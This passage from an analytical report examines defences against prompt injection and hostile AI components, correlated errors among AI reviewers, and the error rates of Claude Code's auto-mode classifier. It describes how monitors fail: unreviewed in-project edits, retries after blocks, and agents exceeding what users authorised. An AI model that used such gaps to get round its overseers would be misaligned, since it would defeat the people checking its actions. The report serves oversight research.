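Protecting each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the repair lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding average losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The margins of error are 6 to 9 points, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little.

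The repair seems to reduce performance more on the attack benchmark's harmless tasks, where it lowered scores by another 8.7 points on average, on top of the 23.5 points lost by protecting each agent. GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% with no protection to 24.7% with the repair, and GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0%. For GPT-5.5, that is a loss of about 21 points to prevent attacks that never succeeded in this test. Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how much it fears attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

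Most of the failures happened because agents committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that an agent needed a step its plan didn't include. In other cases, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the parent agent continued with its plan without detecting the substitution.

These figures also leave out the performance lost to data policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks.

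### The cost of restricting what the planner sees

Planning ahead is hardest when the planner can't predict what it will encounter. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

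Under a cautious tagging rule, an agent that handles sensitive data keeps the sensitive tag from then on and passes it to whatever it produces, so policies block more and more work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this spread without language models. Having more agents reduced the blocking, because each kept its memory separate, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, but no layout eliminated it. Adding agents also adds links to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Routing everything through an orchestrator needs fewer links and lets the orchestrator catch other agents' mistakes, but it spread the tags further because the orchestrator is exposed to all their data.

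A less drastic option is to return a little context from the reading model to the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that CaMeL and similar earlier designs return none. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) measured what happens when some is returned.

Their design has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take those actions but can't read untrusted material. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint, which a detector first checks for planted instructions. For example, the Safe Agent never sees a customer's report of the billing fault, but a hint could tell it that payments repeat when the page times out. Hints could be up to 100 characters long for software repairs and 200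 for AgentDojo.

| Test and design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, no defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repairs, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repairs, Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The zero for software repairs without communication is unsurprising because the acting agent never learned what the fault was, but it still shows how much a short message can help. The comparison with CaMeL is a little unfair because Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. They put its success at about 35% with all ten, so Twin Agent's advantage remains large. The AgentDojo average also obscures a drop in success on the messaging tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%.

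In exchange, the company gives up the guarantee, because Hu and colleagues do not prove that short hints are safe. In their tests, 4.7% of attacks adapted to the design succeeded. Longer hints improved task success but also gave attackers more opportunity. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

### A hostile component instead of an outside attacker

In all these tests, the attacker is outside the system. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes an outsider from an authorised user, a member of the system, and someone who controls its shared infrastructure. Control experiments assume that a member is hostile, and how much protection CaMeL still provides in that case depends on which member is hostile.

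Control-flow integrity holds even if the reading model is hostile, because it depends only on that model having no tools. But a hostile reader can misreport every email, while an outside attacker can influence only the material they planted. The reader could report a wrong invoice number whenever that would cause a false refund, so the company would need stricter data policies. Twin Agent's adaptive test is close to this case, because the attackers fully controlled the Explore Agent. The detector stopped every hostile hint in 175 of 232 tasks. In the other 57, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action 11 times.

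Control-flow integrity gives no protection if the planning model is hostile. It ensures that the agent follows its plan, and a hostile planner can write the theft of customer records into that plan. The repair has the same weakness one level up, because a child agent trusts its parent's instructions completely. Separating instructions from data lets the child identify which words came from its parent, but doesn't help it detect a dishonest parent.

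Data policies could still block some of a hostile planner's steps, and a reviewer can read the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues partly automate that review. Their program translates a plan into a finite set of states and checks every possible path through them against written rules, such as one against disconnecting a computer before the security team approves. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the plan, but it catches only harm that breaks a written rule. Like CaMeL's designers, Nikolaou and colleagues also assumed an honest planner.

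Proofs about monitors have similar limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that a monitor can prevent injected leaks if, before the agent first reads untrusted material, it permanently withdraws the tools that an injection could use. The theorem covers any way the model might misread text as an instruction, but it assumes that the planner and monitor can be trusted and that the model obeys planted instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a hostile model that watches the monitor's responses and uses them to decide when to act. Restricting communication between components may not contain such models either. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that strategic components can do great harm with very little communication.

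The rule behind the repair does carry over. Information shouldn't become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. If the company's trusted model summarises a change that the untrusted model wrote, the summary should keep the untrusted tag because it derives from untrusted work. Dongol's examples add the rule that a user should approve the exact message a tool will send, not just the use of the tool. Otherwise, a planted instruction can use the approval to send something else. An engineer at the billing company should therefore approve the exact code that will go into the product, not a description of it.

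## Whether AI reviewers fail independently

Even if an engineer approves the exact code that goes into a product, AI reviewers will usually decide which code the engineer opens. By the covariance formula, a second AI reviewer helps much less if its misses overlap with the first one's. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Most used exam questions or comparisons of answers, so we should be careful about applying their results to reviewers of hostile work.

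### Measuring shared errors

When two reviewers are both accurate, how often they agree is a poor guide to whether they fail independently. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, they agree on 82% of those changes (the 81% that both catch and the 1% that both miss). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91%. Agreement rises by only nine percentage points, but the share of harmful changes that both miss rises from 1% to 5.5%.

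A better measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy,

similarity = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The correlated pair above scores (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. This equals the correlation between their misses, which is always true when two yes-or-no reviewers have the same miss rate.

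*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts this measure to multiple-choice questions. The adapted version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as complete opposites.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

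That measure shows whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. It would be useless for reviewers that answer only yes or no, because two reviewers that both miss a harmful change always give the same answer. The random baseline is also rather low for both measures, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could both choose them.

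### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found much the same on two public leaderboards:

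| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models overlapped more, even after the analysis accounted for who had made them. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points of overlap on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, and HELM did not include architecture information. More accurate models also overlapped more in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

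Models from different companies can be very similar. On the HELM benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Using both as reviewers would add little independent checking.

A reviewer's similarity to the model it reviews also matters. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). If the billing company's proposer makes an honest mistake, a similar reviewer may therefore make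 the same mistake and approve the work.

### From correlated errors to joint misses

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported one of the highest correlations between models' errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean correlation was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical among people. It was 0.78 after excluding 154 questions whose answers had probably appeared in the models' training data.

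If two reviewers each missed 10% of harmful changes and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, 7.9% of harmful changes would get past both. But the 0.77 is a correlation of forecast errors, not of missed harms. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9, though neither has overlooked anything. Because both errors depend on the same outcome, even excellent forecasters will have correlated errors. Whether six lines of code send customer records to an outside server doesn't depend on luck in this way. Forecast errors also combine questions that resolved yes with questions that resolved no, whereas a miss rate covers only harmful items and depends on the threshold for flagging them.

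Spiro's human figure comes from earlier research, not the same 568 questions, so the comparison with people is rough. The models are also dated. All three forecast much less accurately than the Metaculus community, whereas Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured something closer to a reviewer's misses. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, so each judgement was simply right or wrong. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of 8%, the two-reviewer formula gives

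0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048.

Two such judges would both be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. That is 7.4 times as often, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues observed. The second judge would be right on only 40% of the pairs that the first got wrong.

Wrong labels in the answer key could account for some of this. If 5% of the labels were wrong, two otherwise independent judges, each 97% accurate, would produce almost exactly the same figures, because each would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but accurate judges make so few errors of their own that wrong labels affect their correlation far more.

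*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable answer key, the majority opinion of 100 people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation (ρ) of 0.39. *k* correlated judges are equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. On items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, they were equivalent to 2.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Ambiguous questions and bad labels therefore can't explain all of the overlap in errors.

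Unanimous approval by AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently. Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

### Similar reviewers and weaker reviewers

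A second AI reviewer as capable as the first may miss the same errors, while a weaker one may not be capable enough to check the work.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the weaker reviewer can still be useful. Their small open-weight judges were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of frontier judges. By the formula, a frontier judge with an 8% error rate and a small judge would both be wrong on 3.6% of the pairs, compared with 4.8% for two frontier judges.

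But a weak reviewer also raises false alarms. If the small judge were wrong as often about harmless work, it would flag about 3,400 of the billing company's 9,990 harmless actions, but the engineer has time to read only 108. Letting the judges vote doesn't remove the problem. On the same pairs, the three strongest judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of six frontier and five small judges reached 91.5%. *Beyond fabrication*, a study of mistakes in papers by AI research agents, cites evidence that a different model can find errors that a same-model reviewer misses, but also that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence.

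Nobody had designed these pairs of answers to fool the judge, either. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied weaker models overseeing stronger ones that worked against them. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and measured how skill at overseeing or evading oversight changed with that rating.

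From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two models that argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

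Debate's success rate should be compared with 50%, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The estimates already assume oversight in several stages, in which each model that passes helps oversee a stronger one. Larger capability gaps generally lowered the success rate further.

The 10% for Backdoor Code is a projection, not a measured miss rate of 90%. In the games, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers did better because more of their hidden faults worked, not because they hid them better. The faults were simple and often obvious to people, and the attackers were only role-playing. Engels and colleagues give good reason to expect a large ability gap to weaken review, but much less reason to trust any particular number for the billing company.

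### Different developers, rules and people

Using reviewers from different developers is a much better way to avoid shared errors than using copies of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Mixing model families under a shared prompt still did not make errors independent.

Choosing leading models from different developers may do little to make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built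 specifically to make decisions shared many of their errors with ordinary language models. Using different developers could still make collusion harder, as Drexler argues, because two models can make the same mistakes without having a common aim.

Rule-based checks are more likely to be independent. The company could block any change to its payment files that contacts a server outside an approved list. This rule would stop the six lines even if they looked just like ordinary logging, but it would miss a rounding error that overcharged every customer by a cent.

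The rule adds more protection when the AI reviewer tends to miss the same changes that the rule catches. Suppose half of all harmful changes contact an unapproved server, and the rule catches all of those and nothing else. An AI reviewer with a 10% miss rate might miss 18% of the changes that contact the server and 2% of the other harmful changes. Only 1% of all harmful changes would then get past both checks. If the reviewer instead missed 2% of the changes that contact the server and 18% of the others, 9% would get past both. A hostile model that has information about the rule will avoid the kinds of harm it covers, so rules are most useful when they cover the worst outcomes.

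Human reviewers may also be more independent of one another than AI reviewers are. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panels. The comparison is biased towards people, because the answer key was the human majority's answer and the estimate treated the annotators as interchangeable. People and models may share blind spots too. Before ChatGPT appeared, forecasters on Metaculus tended to be overconfident about the same topics as Spiro's models, perhaps because the models learned from what people had written. That pattern covers only five topics and could be chance.

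Adding a person doesn't reliably improve on the AI alone, either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that some researchers have found that the benefits of human-AI teams depend heavily on the task. An engineer who reads the monitor's verdict first may also repeat its mistakes. The company could ask the engineer to record a judgement before seeing the monitor's score, but this takes the engineer some time and wouldn't reduce how often people miss harm when they work alone.

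### Non-agentic reviewers

Another proposal is to build a reviewer that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, makes a formal safety argument for a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given its training data. The data would distinguish facts from claims. An email that calls a software change safe would be recorded as "someone claimed this", so the predictor would have to explain the claim instead of learning to repeat it. Training would never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody used it.

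The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance that customer records will leave the company if the system releases a change and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. Releasing the change makes the odds about 20 times higher. If the company tolerates at most a tenfold increase, the guardrail withholds the change.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger across many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that such coordinated understatement is rare among possible predictors and that training does not directly reward it. The proof depends on that rarity and on how training behaves. They describe what the system for labelling facts and claims must do, but do not give an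 algorithm for it.

Their guarantee concerns hidden goals, and they explicitly exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation. If nothing in the data helps it recognise a subtle weakness in a new payment system, a perfectly honest predictor can still miss the weakness, and so can an ordinary reviewer trained on similar material. A well-calibrated predictor should at least be less confident where it has little evidence, which would give the company a reason to call in a person.

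The ability gap is a problem here too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, object that if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted system. Bengio and colleagues might welcome that conclusion, since their design can supply any agency it needs through separate code that people can audit. But a company with a capable untrusted model today can't yet replace it with this design. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million to develop the design, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it in November 2026 as still being built, so nobody can yet test it alongside an ordinary reviewer on the same harmful changes and count how many get past both.

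## Review steps in deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents with a built-in AI reviewer, and Anthropic has published error rates for its reviewer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs on a programmer's computer and can edit files, run commands and use the network. It is mostly a unified agent, but its runtime holds some actions until a reviewer approves them. Its record is therefore evidence about checkpoints more than about dividing work into stages.

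Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading constant prompts. Some users avoided the prompts by turning off all checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes auto mode, in which a language model handles the approvals instead. By mid-November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

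### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode allows reading and searching files outright, since neither can change anything, along with any actions the user has chosen always to allow. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder, and handing work to another agent, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

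The classifier checks an action up to twice. In the first, fast check, the model gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If this check doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if this slower check also flags it, then gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

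In the billing repair, these rules would let the agent write, without review, the six lines that copy customer records, because the payment file is inside the project. The classifier would review the agent's attempt to run or release the code. It is instructed to judge a program by what the program does, even if the command that starts it looks innocent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. When the classifier received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

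When the main agent delegates a task, auto mode's classifier checks the task before the second agent starts, because inside the second agent the instruction would look like a request from the user. The same confusion breaks CaMeL's guarantee when protected agents are joined. The classifier checks again when the second agent reports back, but it can then only add a warning.

### Error rates of the two checks

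Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real dangerous actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real dangerous actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode's second check makes the system less safe but much more usable. Auto mode stops an action only if both checks object, so the second check can only release actions the first has flagged. It releases about 95% of the false alarms, which cuts them from 850 to 40 on 10,000 actions, but it also releases about one in nine of the actions the first check was right to flag. The billing company's two reviewers, by contrast, lowered the miss rate because either one could stop an action.

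If each reviewed action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

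The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, and the standard error of such a proportion is

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 52) ≈ 0.052.

Two standard errors either side of the published miss rate give a range of roughly 7% to 28%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable with small counts, runs from 9% to 30%. The true miss rate could be half the published figure or nearly double it. The same calculation for the false alarm rate gives 0.3% to 0.5%.

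These ranges account only for chance. The 52 actions are those that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a classifier to spot too, so I expect the real miss rate to be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, but the classifier may treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the other errors it caused.

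Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and agents that do more than the user wanted. The retry rule suits those agents, since most of them will respond to a block by doing something safer. But it also gives a hostile agent more chances to cause harm. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent that could try until its third block would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), compared with 17% if the session ended at the first block. Attempts at the same harm probably resemble each other, which would lower the 43%, but the billing company might still want a stricter limit for actions that touch customer records.

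### Harm that the classifier can't see

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not, such as a request to clean up files without saying which ones. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%). Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder and never reached auto mode's classifier.

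The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did review. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it did no better than blocking about 30% of actions at random. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous requests and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17% miss rate. But a miss rate measured on one mix of work can be a very poor guide to the miss rate on another.

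A reviewer can't always tell what a command will do by reading it, even when the command looks clear. The command `make clean` normally deletes leftover build files, but a project's settings determine what it deletes, and in one project that could include the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, looks at a short report of what changed, and then keeps the result or restores the old state.

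They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. These are the results with one model as reviewer and different information:

| Reviewer's information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
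| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by treating nearly everything as suspicious. Asking the model to predict the effects made it safer but no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with their reviewer. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set of 682 tasks. They ran both reviewers on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so 62.7% is not the rate for the product Anthropic sells. The comparison does isolate the value of letting the reviewer see effects, because the agent and the reviewing model stayed the same.

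This kind of trial run needs an action that the company can undo, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the reviewer.

Better information also helped in an outside test of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

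Anthropic had studied some of those attacks, so the separate set it never saw is better evidence. On that set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. With a starting miss rate of 12%, those changes would reduce it to nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks like these are rare.

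Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran tests for Anthropic in which attackers' instructions were planted in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the review step had almost nothing to stop. The comparison is more useful for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop, because OpenAI normally combines it with a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach.

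Companies also use monitors on their own internal agents. In October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed these gaps in its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

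### People and the classifier on the same commands

Auto mode replaced people who were approving nearly everything, so its 17% miss rate is better compared with theirs than with a perfect reviewer's. To make that comparison, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

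The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them objected, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would have reduced the miss rate only slightly, from 11.0% for the classifier alone to 10.4% (110 of 1,053). The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. A tired person clicking through prompts is therefore a weak second reviewer, especially for the commands the classifier misses, where a second reviewer is most needed.

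Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain some of it.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study favours the change it wanted to make. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. Programmers maintaining their own company's payment system might read more carefully, although the testers could have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that neither Anthropic's interest in the result nor the testers' lack of a stake is likely to reverse it for routine prompts. The finding doesn't extend to a person who has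 time to think about one important change, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had safer tasks or better habits.

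Looking only at flagged sessions is another problem, because the share that ended in serious harm depends partly on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each mode ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,600 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little to the evidence from the experiment with testers.

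Many users had already turned off some or all manual review. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these had a rule broad enough to approve almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have no reviewer at all. Auto mode ignores the broadest of their rules, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

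According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users did so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

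One explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. They can still correct a bad repair this way, but a leak of customer records may be over before anyone steps in.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that people are more willing to use their judgement on a plan than on a single action. The finding is relevant to Drexler's proposal that people should choose among plans and leave the small steps to machines.

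Time is one likely reason. If the billing company's 10,000 monthly actions belong to 200 tasks, an engineer with nine hours could spend nearly three minutes on each task's plan or about three seconds on each action. A plan also shows what the actions are for, which a reviewer often can't tell from a single command without remembering the earlier ones.

But a user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because they have changed their mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harm. Most single actions are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be reasonable. To learn whether people catch more harm in plans, someone would have to repeat the study with testers, putting a dangerous step in the plan instead of a dangerous command in a prompt. Anthropic didn't report such a test.

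An approved plan may also leave out a harmful step, and the agent may not keep to the plan, as Zhang and colleagues found with their plan-first agents. The figures therefore support dividing review between people and an automatic reviewer. People would approve the plan and the few steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing code that handles customer records, and the automatic reviewer would compare every other action with the plan. The engineer would then make a handful of decisions per session instead of hundreds.

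Auto mode already moves people's attention in this direction, whether or not they use it well. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Requests that auto mode sends to the user after repeated blocks are rare, and the blocks give the user a reason to be suspicious. A person might well read such a request more carefully than one of many routine prompts, but Anthropic's study didn't measure that either.

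### Deferral in breast cancer screening

Medicine has stronger evidence about deferral, because hospitals can assign cases at random and later learn which ones reviewers missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system determined how much human review each examination got.

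In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. A person read every examination and made the final decision, so the AI controlled only whether a second person read it.

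An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the scores directed attention:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

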